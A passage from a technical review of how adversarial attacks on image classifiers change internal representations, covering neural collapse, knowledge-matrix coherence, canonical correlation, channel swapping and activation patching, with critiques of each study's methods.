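The values in the last row are rounding error. At the smallest size, the attack changed the outputs 51 times as much as noise did. The linear estimate for the gap between two logits was 55. The agreement may be partly luck, since the table covers all the outputs, not just that gap, and the attack's effect hardly grew between $\varepsilon$ and $16\varepsilon$. At $32\varepsilon$, the attack changed the outputs only 2.3 times as much as noise did.

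Chen and colleagues also used large harmless perturbations to hide an image's content from people while a network could still classify it. The perturbations did not lower accuracy, whereas Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 lowered it by 32.46 percentage points. By one standard measure of visual similarity, the perturbations obscured the images more than the noise did, and by another they obscured them less.

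If the first layer discards a perturbation, every later activation stays the same, including the part of the last feature layer that doesn't affect the logits. To move the features along the null space of $W$, a perturbation has to pass through all the earlier layers and produce a change that only the last layer discards.

The nonlinear layers in between can also discard changes, and which changes they discard depends on the image. ReLUs output zero for negative inputs, so changes to inputs that stay negative have no effect. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small patch, so changes to the other values have no effect unless one of them overtakes the largest. An ordinary classifier can therefore lose much of a perturbation before the last feature layer.

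### Neural collapse

If training continues long after a network classifies every training image correctly, its last-layer features settle into a simple pattern. Papyan, Han and Donoho described this pattern in 2020 and named it neural collapse. Let $\mu_c$ be the class mean, the average feature vector of the training images in class $c$, and let $\mu_G$ be the average over all classes. Under neural collapse:

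- The features of each training image approach their class mean.
- The vectors $\mu_c - \mu_G$ approach equal lengths and equal angles to one another. The cosine of the angle approaches $-1/(C-1)$ for $C$ classes, which is the widest equal separation possible.
- Each row of $W$ comes to point in the same direction as $\mu_c - \mu_G$ for its class.
- The network's answer becomes the class whose mean is nearest.

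With three classes, the class means form an equilateral triangle, and the angle between any two of them, measured from the triangle's center, is 120 degrees. With ten classes, the angle is 96.4 degrees. The general shape is called a simplex.

Su and colleagues asked whether this pattern survives an attack. They trained a ResNet-18 and a VGG11, an older design without skip connections, for 400 passes through the training data. They used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and repeated the tests on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The main attack on CIFAR was PGD with a max-norm budget of 8/255.

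The control was Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 per color value. On CIFAR-10 its typical $L_2$ length is about 1.74, which is also the maximum the PGD budget allows. The noise was therefore at least about as large as the attack in $L_2$ length, although it changed some individual values by more than 8/255.

Noise barely disturbed the collapse, and the curves for noisy images were so close to the clean ones that Su and colleagues left them out of their plots. When they grouped PGD-attacked images by true class, the pattern disappeared. When they grouped them by the class the network assigned, each group's mean lay in nearly the same direction from $\mu_G$ as the clean mean of that wrong class. For scale, they give 0.2 radians, or 11.4 degrees, compared with 96.4 degrees between classes. They call this "cluster leaping".

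PGD tries to raise the loss, which only requires the true class's logit to fall relative to the others. The attacked features don't have to end up near a wrong class for this to happen, and could instead end up between several classes or far from all of them.

The new positions only approximately match the clean pattern. The averages of the attacked groups varied in length, whereas those of the clean classes were nearly equal. The attack also sent many more images to some classes than to others, which makes the usual measures of collapse unreliable because they require groups of equal size.

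To avoid this imbalance, Su and colleagues ran targeted attacks that pushed each class toward the next one on the list, and the last toward the first. Every attack succeeded. The group averages were separated by nearly equal angles and lined up with the rows of $W$, but their lengths remained uneven and the features were more spread out than clean ones. In separate tests with smaller budgets, PGD disturbed the pattern less.

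### From clusters to the null space

Under collapse, the vectors $\mu_c - \mu_G$ lie in the row space of $W$, because the rows point along them. Suppose an attack moves the features from the mean of class $y$ to a point in the direction of class $t$, at $\lambda$ times the usual distance from $\mu_G$. The change is

$$\Delta = \lambda(\mu_t - \mu_G) - (\mu_y - \mu_G)$$

Both terms lie in the row space for any $\lambda$, so the null-space share of this change would be zero even with uneven lengths, compared with about 98% for a random direction in a 512-dimensional feature space. An angular error of 11.4 degrees makes little difference, because it puts only about 4% of an average's squared length outside the direction of the class mean.

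We can infer that, on training images, attacks change the last feature layer mainly in ways that affect the logits. However, Su and colleagues did not project the changes onto the null space, and given their measurements, the part of the change that does not affect the logits could be larger than we would infer from the angles.

The angles describe averages, which can hide changes in individual images. For example, the features of each attacked image could have one component along the wrong class mean and an equally long component in the null space, pointing in an unrelated direction for each image. Every image would then be 45 degrees from the class mean, with half of its squared length in the null space, but the average of 5,000 such images would be only about 0.8 degrees from it.

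Their measure of spread wouldn't reveal this either. It is

$$\operatorname{tr}\big(\Sigma_{\text{between}}^{+}\,\Sigma_{\text{within}}\big)$$

where $\Sigma_{\text{within}}$ is the covariance of the features around their class means, $\Sigma_{\text{between}}$ is the covariance of the class means themselves, and $\operatorname{tr}$ is the sum of the diagonal entries. The pseudoinverse of $\Sigma_{\text{between}}$ is zero in every direction at right angles to the vectors $\mu_c - \mu_G$. In a ten-class network, the measure therefore counts spread along at most nine directions.

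For example, suppose two classes have means at $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$. If the features vary widely in the vertical direction but not at all in the horizontal one, the measure is zero, as it is under perfect collapse. Under collapse, the directions that the measure leaves out are exactly the null space of $W$, so the extra spread that Su and colleagues found after targeted attacks is in directions that affect the logits. Their figures would be the same however much the features spread in the null space.

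One could settle the question by computing the null-space share for each attacked image separately.

The inference is also limited to training images, while most evaluations of attacks use test images. Earlier researchers found that neural collapse does not hold on test images, and Su and colleagues confirmed this. Test features can lie far from their class means, so an attack on a test image might also change the null-space part substantially.

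A small non-logit change at this layer wouldn't contradict the result of Bai and colleagues. Their network is invertible, so it can't discard any information about its input, but an ordinary network can remove much of the difference between the clean and attacked images before the last feature layer. A small change at this layer also wouldn't imply a small change in earlier layers, where collapse is weaker.

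### Networks trained to resist attacks

Adversarial training changed the result. Su and colleagues trained networks on PGD-attacked images until the networks classified every attacked image correctly. The features of both clean and attacked training images then clustered tightly around their class means, and the clean and attacked means for each class coincided. The attacked features were still more spread out than the clean ones. An attack on such a network therefore leaves a training image's features near the mean of its true class.

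During training, the angle between the two sets of class means first grew and then shrank. Su and colleagues suggest that at first the network was too inaccurate for attacks to move features between clusters. Attacks became more effective as distinct clusters formed, and further training then brought the attacked features back to the correct clusters.

TRADES is another defense. It trains the network to classify clean images correctly while keeping its probabilities for attacked images close to those for the originals:

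$$J(x, y) + \beta \cdot \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The coefficient $\beta$, set to 6 here, weights this term. Training drove both terms close to zero, but the networks did not collapse. The measures of collapse were about ten times as large as they were after adversarial training, for both clean and attacked images, and the class means did not approach a simplex.

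So a network can resist attacks without neural collapse, and the argument that the class means lie in the row space doesn't apply to TRADES networks. Their null-space share could therefore be quite different. On test images, both defenses produced even less collapse than ordinary training.

### Knowledge matrices

Even a direct measurement of the null-space share would depend on the scale of each feature, which is partly arbitrary. In a ReLU network one can triple a feature and divide the weights that use it by three without changing any logit. Suppose a single logit is the sum of two features, and an attack raises the first feature by 1:

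| Version of the network | Weights | Change in the features | Null-space share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $(1, 1)$ | $(1, 0)$ | 50% |
| First feature tripled | $(1/3, 1)$ | $(3, 0)$ | 90% |
| Second feature tripled | $(1, 1/3)$ | $(1, 0)$ | 10% |

All three networks compute the same function. Because hidden activations depend on such choices, *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (Armenta, 2026) instead studies the knowledge matrix, which Leblanc and colleagues introduced in 2024.

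A knowledge matrix records how each pixel value contributes to each logit near a particular image. Around almost any image there is a region in which the same ReLUs are active. Within it, the logits are exactly

$$z = Gx + c$$

where $G$ contains the slope of every logit with respect to every pixel value, and $c$ collects the effect of all the constant offsets in the network. Multiplying each column of $G$ by the corresponding pixel value and adding $c$ as a final column gives the knowledge matrix:

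$$M(x) = \big[\,G\,\operatorname{diag}(x) \;\big|\; c\,\big]$$

The entries in each row of $M$ add up to the logit of that row's class. For a 224-by-224-pixel photograph and 1,000 classes, $M$ has 1,000 rows and 150,529 columns.

Suppose an attack changes the matrix by $\Delta M$ and the logits by $\Delta z$, and let $d$ be the number of pixel values. Armenta splits the change by replacing each row with its average and putting what is left in a second matrix, $Q$:

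$$\Delta M = \frac{\Delta z\,\mathbf{1}^\top}{d+1} + Q, \qquad \|\Delta M\|_F^2 = \frac{\|\Delta z\|_2^2}{d+1} + \|Q\|_F^2$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones and $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. Each row of $Q$ sums to zero, so $Q$ does not affect the change in the logits. Armenta calls $Q$ the logit-invisible part and the other term the logit-visible part.

The visible share is usually tiny because $d$ is so large, so Armenta multiplies it by $d + 1$ and calls the result the coherence:

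$$A = \frac{\|\Delta z\|_2^2}{\|\Delta M\|_F^2}$$

To see how it behaves, take the single logit $z = 2x_1 + x_2 + 1$ at the point $(1, 2)$, where $M = (2, 2, 1)$:

| Step | Change in $M$ | Change in the logit | $A$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0)$ | $(2, 0, 0)$ | 2 | 1 |
| $(1, 2)$ | $(2, 2, 0)$ | 4 | 2 |
| $(1, -2)$ | $(2, -2, 0)$ | 0 | 0 |

Within one region, changing a single pixel value gives $A = 1$ whenever it affects the logits. Changing several pixel values can give any $A$ from 0, if their effects cancel, to $d$, if they reinforce one another fully. If the entries of $\Delta M$ were independent random numbers with mean zero, $A$ would also be about 1. A value below 1 therefore means the changes cancel more than they would by chance.

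$M$ depends only on how the logits respond to the pixels and is not a set of activations in any layer, so the logit-invisible part is not the same as the non-logit part of a representation. If $\mathbf{J}$ is the Jacobian of the last features, then $G = W\mathbf{J}$, and multiplying by $W$ removes any change in the null space of $W$. Adding a feature that no logit uses therefore changes the activations but not $M$. Knowledge matrices avoid the problem of scale, but they can't show how far an attack moves the features within the null space.

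### Six attacks on six networks

Armenta measured the coherence of six attacks, FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool, APGD and Square. DeepFool repeatedly steps toward the nearest class boundary, using a linear approximation. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Square uses no gradients and tries random changes to square patches of the image.

The table gives the median coherence for six networks trained on ImageNet. Each value comes from 200 pairs of clean and attacked images, of which 110 to 200 were usable.

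| Attack | ResNet-152 | DenseNet-121 | GoogLeNet | ResNet-18 | AlexNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.100 | 0.216 | 0.203 | 0.338 | 1.72 | 1.25 |
| APGD | 0.113 | 0.192 | 0.228 | 0.229 | 1.28 | 0.837 |
| FGSM | 0.030 | 0.061 | 0.050 | 0.093 | 0.453 | 0.191 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.024 | 0.027 | 0.037 | 0.055 | 0.168 | 0.062 |
| Square | 0.015 | 0.027 | 0.018 | 0.037 | 0.228 | 0.083 |
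| DeepFool | 0.016 | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.015 | 0.099 | 0.026 |

In the first three networks, the focus of the study, no median exceeds 0.23. For a linear classifier with one logit and normally distributed weights, $A$ would be about $0.64\,d$, or roughly 96,000 for an image of this size, because FGSM moves every pixel in the direction that helps the attack. With 1,000 unrelated logits, of which the attack steers two, $A$ would still be about 100.

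The low values therefore suggest that the slopes in $G$ change greatly between the clean and the attacked image. This may still be consistent with the nearly constant rate of change that Roth and colleagues saw along attack directions, because changes in the slopes of individual pixels can cancel in the sum of their effects.

ReLUs that switch on or off along the way are a likely cause. A ReLU's input is zero when it switches, so the logits stay continuous but their slopes jump. Armenta proves that each switch adds a term to $\Delta M$ whose rows sum to zero, and conjectures that attacks that cause more switches have lower coherence. In a pilot test on VGG, the rank correlation between the number of units that differed and the coherence was between −0.30 and −0.34 for three attacks, after adjusting for the change in the logits. These results modestly support the conjecture, but they come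 from one network and one set of 200 images.

The attacks rank in much the same order in every network. PGD and APGD have the highest coherence in all six networks, FGSM comes next, and the other three are lowest. Kendall's coefficient of concordance is 0.921, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no agreement.

Armenta attributes this order to how far each attack goes past the class boundary, so it doesn't show that PGD leaves more of the network undisturbed. Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool and Square stop soon after the predicted class changes, whereas PGD and APGD keep pushing the logits apart. The change in the logits varied much more between attacks than the change in $M$ did. The ranking of attacks by the change in the logits alone was even more consistent across networks, with a coefficient of 0.975.

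The change in the logits may not fully explain the order. In a larger test with up to 1,000 pairs per attack on the first three networks, the ranking by coherence had a coefficient of 0.975, and the ranking by logit change had only 0.822. But for ResNet-152, the differences among FGSM, Carlini-Wagner, Square and DeepFool were within sampling error.

### Canonical correlation and the size of the attack

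In *Not So Robust after All*, Garaev, Rasheed and Khan (2024) compared attacks by their effect on the classifier's activations. They used SVCCA, a version of canonical correlation analysis that first drops the directions along which the features vary least. It then finds a weighted sum of the clean features and a weighted sum of the attacked features that correlate as strongly as possible across images, and repeats this for further pairs of sums. An average correlation near 1 means the attacked features are nearly a linear function of the clean ones.

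The table gives the average correlations for three ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10, two of which had undergone adversarial training with PGD.

| Attack | Budget | Ordinary training | Adversarial training, $L_2$ | Adversarial training, $L_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | $L_2$, 0.25 | 0.833 | 0.982 | 0.991 |
| PGD | $L_2$, 0.25 | 0.686 | 0.981 | 0.989 |
| FGSM | $L_\infty$, 0.025 | 0.618 | 0.780 | 0.837 |
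| PGD | $L_\infty$, 0.025 | 0.587 | 0.751 | 0.822 |

The $L_\infty$ attacks gave the lowest correlations in every network, even the one trained against such attacks. Garaev and colleagues conclude that $L_\infty$ attacks disturb representations most and that testing with only $L_2$ attacks can make a network seem more secure than it is.

But the $L_\infty$ attacks were also much larger. Shifting all 3,072 values by 0.025 gives a perturbation with an $L_2$ length of 1.39, more than five times the $L_2$ budget of 0.25. With a slightly larger $L_\infty$ budget of 0.03, Garaev and colleagues measured $L_2$ lengths of about 1.3 to 1.7 for successful PGD perturbations of the ordinary network. The lower correlations may therefore be due to the size of the perturbations rather than the norm that limits them.

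With the same $L_2$ budget, PGD lowered the correlation in the ordinary network to 0.686 and FGSM only to 0.833, so taking many steps disturbed the features more. In the adversarially trained networks, the two attacks had almost the same effect.

The exact values call for some caution because each calculation used 128 images, while ResNet-50 has 2,048 last-layer features. With more features than images, canonical correlation can find perfect matches by chance, so the result depends on how many directions SVCCA drops beforehand. Dropping directions also makes SVCCA sensitive to the scale of individual features, as Armenta notes, whereas plain canonical correlation is not.

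A low correlation doesn't show that the non-logit part moved, because the average mixes directions that affect the logits with ones that don't. If an attack sends images of the same class to several different wrong clusters, the correlation falls even if nothing changes in the null space. Garaev and colleagues also plotted a ResNet-18's features in two dimensions, coloring each point by its true class. The classes formed separate clusters for clean images and overlapped heavily after an attack, most of all after $L_\infty$ PGD. Because the colors show the true class, cluster leaping would produce the same overlap.

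Canonical correlation can also miss very large changes. In the targeted attacks by Su and colleagues, each class moved toward the next one on the list. If every class had moved as a tight cluster, a linear transformation plus a constant could have mapped the ten old positions exactly onto the ten new ones. The correlation would then have been close to 1, even though the network misclassified every image.

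## Where in the network the change arises and which channels carry it

An attack changes a network's activations from the first layer on, because the attacked image differs from the clean one. In ordinary classifiers this change is small at first compared with the differences between classes, but it grows through the layers. At the last feature layer, it can move a training image's features to the mean of a wrong class.

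We can't tell from the size of the change which parts of it cause the wrong answer, so experimenters have replaced individual channels to find out. A channel is the output of one learned filter at every position in the image. In one small network, replacing three of the 16 channels in the first layer was enough to make nearly every answer wrong.

### Growth from layer to layer

Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) made an early measurement of this growth while trying to build a defense. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, they trained a second network to restore the original pixels of attacked ImageNet photographs before the classifier saw them. On their stronger attacks, this network reduced the average pixel error from 0.0437 to 0.0164, but the classifier's accuracy fell from 14.4% to 13.8%.

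To find out why, they measured the relative change at each layer $l$, where $h_l$ is the representation at that layer and the norm is the sum of absolute values:

$$E_l = \frac{\|h_l(x') - h_l(x)\|_1}{\|h_l(x)\|_1}$$

On average over 30 attacked images, the effect of the perturbation left after cleaning grew from layer to layer. At the top layer, it was close to the effect of the full attack and much larger than that of Gaussian noise. This growth was named the error amplification effect.

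They then trained a denoiser to match the original photograph's logits instead of its pixels. Accuracy rose to 69.2%, even though the denoised images' pixels differed more from the originals than the attacked images' pixels did. The size of a perturbation in the pixels is therefore a poor guide to its size at the top of the network. The attacks in this test targeted the classifier alone, so an attacker who knew about the denoiser might do much better.

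A short calculation shows what growth in $E_l$ means. Take a ReLU layer without constant offsets and a change $\Delta$ too small to switch any ReLU on or off. For that image, the layer multiplies both the representation and the change by the same matrix $A$, so

$$\frac{E_{l+1}}{E_l} = \frac{\|A\Delta\|_1 / \|\Delta\|_1}{\|Ah_l\|_1 / \|h_l\|_1}$$

The relative change $E_l$ grows whenever a layer amplifies the attack's change more than the image's own representation. For example, a layer that halves the size of the representation but preserves the size of the change doubles $E_l$.

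$E_l$ also depends on constant offsets in the features. If the clean features are $(1, 2)$ and the attacked ones $(2, 2)$, $E_l$ is 1/3. Adding 10 to every feature lowers it to 1/23, even though the next layer can subtract the 10. Liao and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing attacks with noise at the same layer, where the denominator is the same.

Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, examined individual channels in the middle of a ResNet-50. On a clean photograph of a digital clock, one channel responded mostly to the relevant parts of the picture. After a PGD attack that made the network classify the image as a space heater, the channel also responded across the background. They considered this noise real but hard to measure, because changing a network's architecture or training tends to change the scale of all its features.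 They cite earlier work, including that of Liao and colleagues, for the finding that the noise grows with depth.

*Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* adds blocks that smooth the features at four points in a network. Under a ten-step PGD attack, an adversarially trained ResNet-152 classified 55.7% of ImageNet photographs correctly with the blocks and 52.5% without them. The paper's headline comparison is with an earlier method's 27.9%, but most of that gap comes from differences other than the smoothing. The 3.2-point gain from the blocks suggests that noise in the features contributes to errors, but does not show that it is the main cause.

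### What the early layers still separate

At each layer of a ResNet-18 and a VGG11, Su and colleagues computed the class means of the clean training images and assigned every attacked image to the class with the nearest mean. In the early layers of ordinarily trained networks, this rule correctly classified about 40% of attacked CIFAR-10 images in both the training and test sets. Guessing would give 10%, and the full networks' accuracy under PGD was essentially zero. The advantage disappeared in the later layers.

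The usual measure of spread around the class means was also about the same for clean and attacked images in the early layers. Su and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of image are indistinguishable there, but the evidence doesn't show this, because two groups of points can be equally spread out and still lie in different places.

Their method may also have hidden some of the change. When a layer's output was too large for the calculation, they first averaged neighboring positions. If an attack raised a feature by 1 at one position and lowered it by 1 at the next, averaging the two would cancel the change.

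The 40% doesn't measure security either, because PGD attacked the full network, not the nearest-mean rule. Attacking the rule directly would probably work much better. The result does show that an attack on the network's final answer leaves a good deal of class information intact in the early layers.

The early-layer rule did worse on attacked images in adversarially trained networks than in ordinary networks. Su and colleagues note that the two figures aren't directly comparable. Each attack was specific to its network, so the two sets of attacked images differed.

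Steady growth across layers is enough to explain how a small change in the early layers can produce a wrong class at the end, without an unusually large increase at any single layer. Suppose an attack's change is 5% of the typical distance between two classes in the first layer, and each of the next ten layers enlarges it by a factor of 1.3 relative to that distance. The change then reaches 69% of the distance, more than halfway to the other class.

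### Why a large change may not matter

All these measurements show how much a representation changes, but not whether the change affects the classifier's output. Later layers may respond strongly to a small change in one channel and barely at all to a large change in another.

Suppose two channels have the values $a$ and $b$, and the correct class leads by a margin of $10a + 0.1b$. An attack lowers $a$ from 0.1 to −0.1 and raises $b$ from 1 to 6. The table shows what happens if we insert the attacked values into the clean representation one at a time.

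| Attacked values inserted | $a$ | $b$ | Lead of the correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Only $b$ | 0.1 | 6 | 1.6 |
| Only $a$ | −0.1 | 1 | −0.9 |
| Both | −0.1 | 6 | −0.4 |

The change in $b$ is 25 times as large as the change in $a$, but only the change in $a$ causes the error. The change in $b$ slightly helps the correct class. Inserting each change separately shows which channel is responsible, which can't be inferred from the sizes of the changes.

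### Attacked channels in a clean representation

Coppola and Lee (2024), in *Investigating and Unmasking Feature-Level Vulnerabilities of CNNs to Adversarial Perturbations*, ran this kind of experiment on real networks. They cut each network in two after its first convolution, so that $g_A$ is the first layer and $g_B$ is everything after it. For each image they took four steps:

1. Run the clean image through the network and keep the first layer's output, $h = g_A(x)$, and the logits.
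2. Attack the image and keep the first layer's output for the attacked version, $h' = g_A(x')$.
3. Choose a set of channels and build a mixed output that takes those channels from $h'$ and all the others from $h$.
4. Run $g_B$ on the mixed output and compare the logits and the answer with those for the clean image.

They used only test images that the network classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. The main attack was APGD, also known as Auto-PGD.

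| Images | Network | Channels in first layer | Channels swapped | Largest loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, only 3s and 7s | Four convolutional layers | 16 | 7 | over 70 points |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 16 | 1 | 19 points |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 16 | 3 | 98 points |
| Ten ImageNet classes | EfficientNetV2 | 32 | 4 | over 50 points |

On CIFAR-10, swapping the most damaging of the 560 possible sets of three channels cut accuracy by 98 points, but most sets had little effect. The channels that did the most damage in threes also did the most damage alone. Most sets of seven had a large effect, though a few still did almost nothing.

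Three channels in this layer hold 3,072 numbers, one per channel for each of the 32 by 32 positions. This is as many as the image itself holds, so in principle three channels could carry the entire perturbation, which makes it less surprising that they can be enough. However, most other sets of three channels barely affected the answer, even though they are the same size. The damage therefore depends on which features the filters respond to and how strongly the later layers use them.

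Coppola and Lee repeated the CIFAR-10 test with Carlini-Wagner and with Hop-Skip-Jump, an attack that uses only the network's inputs and outputs. Both attacks needed almost all the channels to reduce accuracy severely. But when the researchers ranked sets of channels by their effect on the logits, the order was nearly the same for all three attacks.

They conclude that different attacks affect the inside of the network in very different ways, and that these two spread their perturbations over more channels. A simpler explanation is that Carlini-Wagner stops close to the class boundary. Suppose the correct class leads by 2, and three channels carry 60% of any attack's effect on that lead:

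- Auto-PGD pushes the lead to −10. The three channels alone bring it to −5.2, and the answer is wrong.
- Carlini-Wagner pushes the lead to −0.1. The three channels alone bring it to 0.74, and the answer is still right.

Both attacks spread their effect over the channels in exactly the same way here, but Carlini-Wagner needs about 95% of its effect to succeed. This may be because it looks for the smallest perturbation that works, which leaves little effect to spare. The same explanation applies to Hop-Skip-Jump, which also minimizes its perturbation. It fits the shared channel ranking better than a difference in mechanism does.

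Channels whose filters had larger weights also tended to rank as more vulnerable. Coppola and Lee suggest that larger weights amplify the adversarial noise more. This is plausible, but the evidence is limited. The many points in each CIFAR-10 plot come from only 16 channels, because each channel is plotted once for every number of swapped channels from 1 to 15. The size of a filter's weights is also partly arbitrary, because a standard ResNet-20 rescales each channel right after the first convolution.

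A mixed output may also be one that no image would produce. The first layer turns 3,072 pixel values into 16,384 outputs, so most combinations of outputs don't correspond to any image, and the network might fail on a mixture for that reason alone. Most triples did little harm, which suggests that mixing alone doesn't cause the failures. But the mismatch may be greater in some channels than in others, and a comparison with channels taken from randomly perturbed images would be a better test.

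The experiments cover one layer in each of three fairly small networks. *First line of defense* (2024) gives some further evidence that the first layer matters. It reports higher accuracy under FGSM, PGD and other attacks after changing only that layer, which got more and larger filters and a max-pooling step. However, this also changes the inputs that later layers receive during training, so those layers may account for part of the improvement.

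### Clean channels in an attacked run

One can also reverse the swap by running the network on the attacked image and restoring selected channels to their clean values. Language-model researchers call this activation patching. In a Stanford student project, *What Can Activation Patching Tell Us About Adversarial Examples?*, Rathi and Yu applied it to GoogLeNet and 256 ImageNet photographs under targeted PGD attacks.

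They patched one channel at a time in every convolutional layer. Let $d$ be the lead of the original class over the attack's target class, measured in logits. The patch effect is

$$\frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{attacked}}}{d_{\text{clean}} - d_{\text{attacked}}}$$

The patch effect is 0 if patching changes nothing and 1 if it restores the full lead. For nearly every image, one channel stood out, with an effect about 0.2 above the average. Rathi and Yu describe this as localizing the attack's effect to a single unit, but an effect of 0.2 is usually too small to correct the answer. If the clean lead was 8 and the attack changed it to −12, a patch effect of 0.2 raises it only to −8.

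The most influential channel depended on both the image and the target class. Across the 256 images, 184 different channels were the most influential at least once. There were still 54 with one photograph and 256 target classes, and 87 with 256 photographs and one target class. Rathi and Yu found no universal channel that responds to attacks.

Of these 256 channels, 254 were late in the network, in layer 32 or later. Patching small groups of connected channels, usually two or three, raised the average effect only to 0.26. Rathi and Yu infer that GoogLeNet processes clean and attacked images similarly at first and that PGD exploits its later layers.

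This doesn't necessarily contradict Coppola and Lee, because inserting an attacked channel tests whether it is enough to cause an error, while restoring a channel tests whether the error depends on it. If any one of ten attacked channels is enough to cause an error, inserting one into a clean representation causes it, but restoring one in an attacked representation leaves nine that still do. Restoring one of the 64 channels in GoogLeNet's first layer leaves 63 attacked, so a small patch effect doesn't show that the early channels are harmless. A fairer comparison would restore many early channels together, or insert attacked late channels into a clean run.

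In a last experiment, Rathi and Yu adjusted each attacked image until the most influential channel returned to its value on the clean image. GoogLeNet then classified 21.86% of the images correctly, up from zero. Only 7.03% kept the label the attack had produced, so most images moved to a different wrong label. The additional pixel changes may have disrupted the attack regardless of which channel they targeted. Repeating the test with randomly chosen channels would show how much of the recovery depended on the particular channel.

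### Concepts, attention and sparse features

Channels aren't labeled, so we can't tell from a patch effect what information was lost. A linear probe can help. It is a linear classifier that learns to detect a concept, such as "yellow" or "sphere", from the activations of one layer.

Some preliminary experiments adapted CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, to classify fruit and vegetables, and then applied probes to its layers. As an iterative attack changed the classification of a lemon image to "tomato", the last layer's probe for an oval shape responded less and its probe for a sphere responded more. The sphere probes in the first and middle layers hardly changed. When the target was "banana", the probes for yellow stayed the same throughout the attack, which makes sense because lemons and bananas are both yellow.

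These are a few selected examples. The probes for spheres worked less well in the early layers even on clean images, so a flat response there may mean only that the probe was insensitive. In the last layer, a probe may respond to "tomato" in general rather than to roundness, since the two nearly always occur together in the training images. We would expect the same result if the features simply moved toward those of tomatoes.

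Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, compared how a vision transformer processes clean and altered images. This kind of network cuts an image into patches and uses attention weights to determine how much each patch draws on every other. The paper's title is misleading here, because the images were altered with blur or noise that wasn't designed to fool the network. The results provide a baseline for blur and noise, but they aren't evidence about attacks.

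One measurement was the entropy of the attention weights, $-\sum_j A_j \log A_j$, where $A_j$ is the share of attention that goes to patch $j$. Entropy is zero if all attention goes to one patch and highest if every patch gets an equal share. The difference in entropy between clean and altered images changed sign from the early to the later layers. The paper gives opposite interpretations of that sign in different places, so it isn't clear which images had more concentrated attention.

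Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse autoencoder on the transformer's second-to-last layer. The autoencoder rewrites the layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. After further training on strongly blurred images, the transformer's accuracy on new blurred images rose from 64.9% to 75.3%, but the similarity between the sparse features of clean and blurred images hardly changed.

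A network can become more accurate on altered images without making their features noticeably closer to those of the clean images. Gao and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each network, which makes small differences hard to interpret. They also applied the final classifier to the intermediate layers and found that the correct class became the top prediction at an earlier layer after the extra training. This effect was clearer for blur than for noise.

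### Distance moved and accuracy lost

The distance an attack moves the features may also be a poor indicator of robustness if accuracy can improve without the features becoming more alike. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne, 2026) compared this distance with robustness in 48 small networks trained on 1,000 MNIST digits. Three were trained normally, and the other 45 were trained adversarially with one of three single-step attacks at one of five budgets.

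For each network, they mapped clean and attacked images together into three dimensions, using the 64 features of the last hidden layer. In this map they measured displacement, the average distance between an image's clean and attacked positions divided by the typical distance between two clean images. They also counted how often an attacked image's ten nearest clean neighbors included its own clean version.

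The networks trained against what the paper calls the $L_\infty$ attack lost the least accuracy when tested on that attack. But averaged over all three attacks, they had the largest displacement of any adversarially trained group at the three highest budgets. At the highest budget, their displacement was 0.233, and only 30% of attacked images still had their clean version nearby. Ismalej and colleagues conclude that defenses can rank in opposite orders by accuracy and by geometry.

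Much of this reversal comes from comparing results under different attacks. The paper's $L_\infty$ attack divides the gradient by its largest entry, so only the pixel with the largest gradient moves by the full budget, while FGSM moves every pixel by that amount. With a gradient of $(2, 1, 0.5)$ and a budget of 0.1, the $L_\infty$ attack changes the pixels by 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025, and FGSM changes each by 0.1. In one comparison at equal budgets, an undefended network lost 5.5 points of accuracy to the paper's attack and 23.2 to FGSM. A network that does well against the weaker attack isn't necessarily more robust.

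When all the networks faced FGSM at the highest budget, the two measures agreed on the order:

| Training | Accuracy lost | Displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.6 points | 0.414 |
| Against the $L_\infty$ attack | 72.1 points | 0.300 |
| Against FGSM | 32.6 points | 0.206 |

Training against the $L_\infty$ attack reduced feature displacement 55% as much as FGSM training did, but reduced the loss of accuracy only 25% as much. A network's features can therefore become considerably more stable while the network still misclassifies nearly as many inputs.

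The map also makes distances harder to interpret. Its construction links each clean image to its attacked version, with a strength that depends on how far apart they are relative to the average pair, so doubling the distance between every pair would leave these links just as strong. Because the map bends the original feature space, one also can't split a displacement on the map into a part that affects the logits and a part that doesn't.

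### What happens during the attack

Apart from the CLIP probes, these studies cover only finished attacks or harmless changes. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) tracked PGD over its 20 steps on a small clothing-image classifier, recording the loss, the predicted class and the cosine between successive gradients with respect to the image at each step. It didn't record hidden activations, so its evidence about the representation is indirect.

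With ordinary training, most images failed at the first step of the attack. Two adversarially trained networks, one trained with a budget of 0.1 and the other with 0.2, had similar average losses throughout an attack with a budget of 0.1. Similar losses are expected, because the networks' accuracies under attacks with that budget were also close, at 72.98% and 75.26%. Durgule finds the similar losses notable because the networks had very different accuracies under attack, 8.35% and 68.24%, but those accuracies came from attacks with a budget of 0.2.

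In the notation used earlier, the gradient at each step is $\mathbf{J}^\top W^\top g$, so if its direction changes sharply between steps, either the Jacobian or the weighting of the logits, $g$, has changed. At the first step, the average cosine between successive gradients was 0.758 (about 41 degrees) in the network trained with the smaller budget and 0.198 (about 79 degrees) in the network trained with the larger one. Successive steps in the latter network therefore push the image in nearly unrelated directions at first. A Jacobian computed at the starting image might predict later changes in that network's features poorly, even though it was the more robust of the two.

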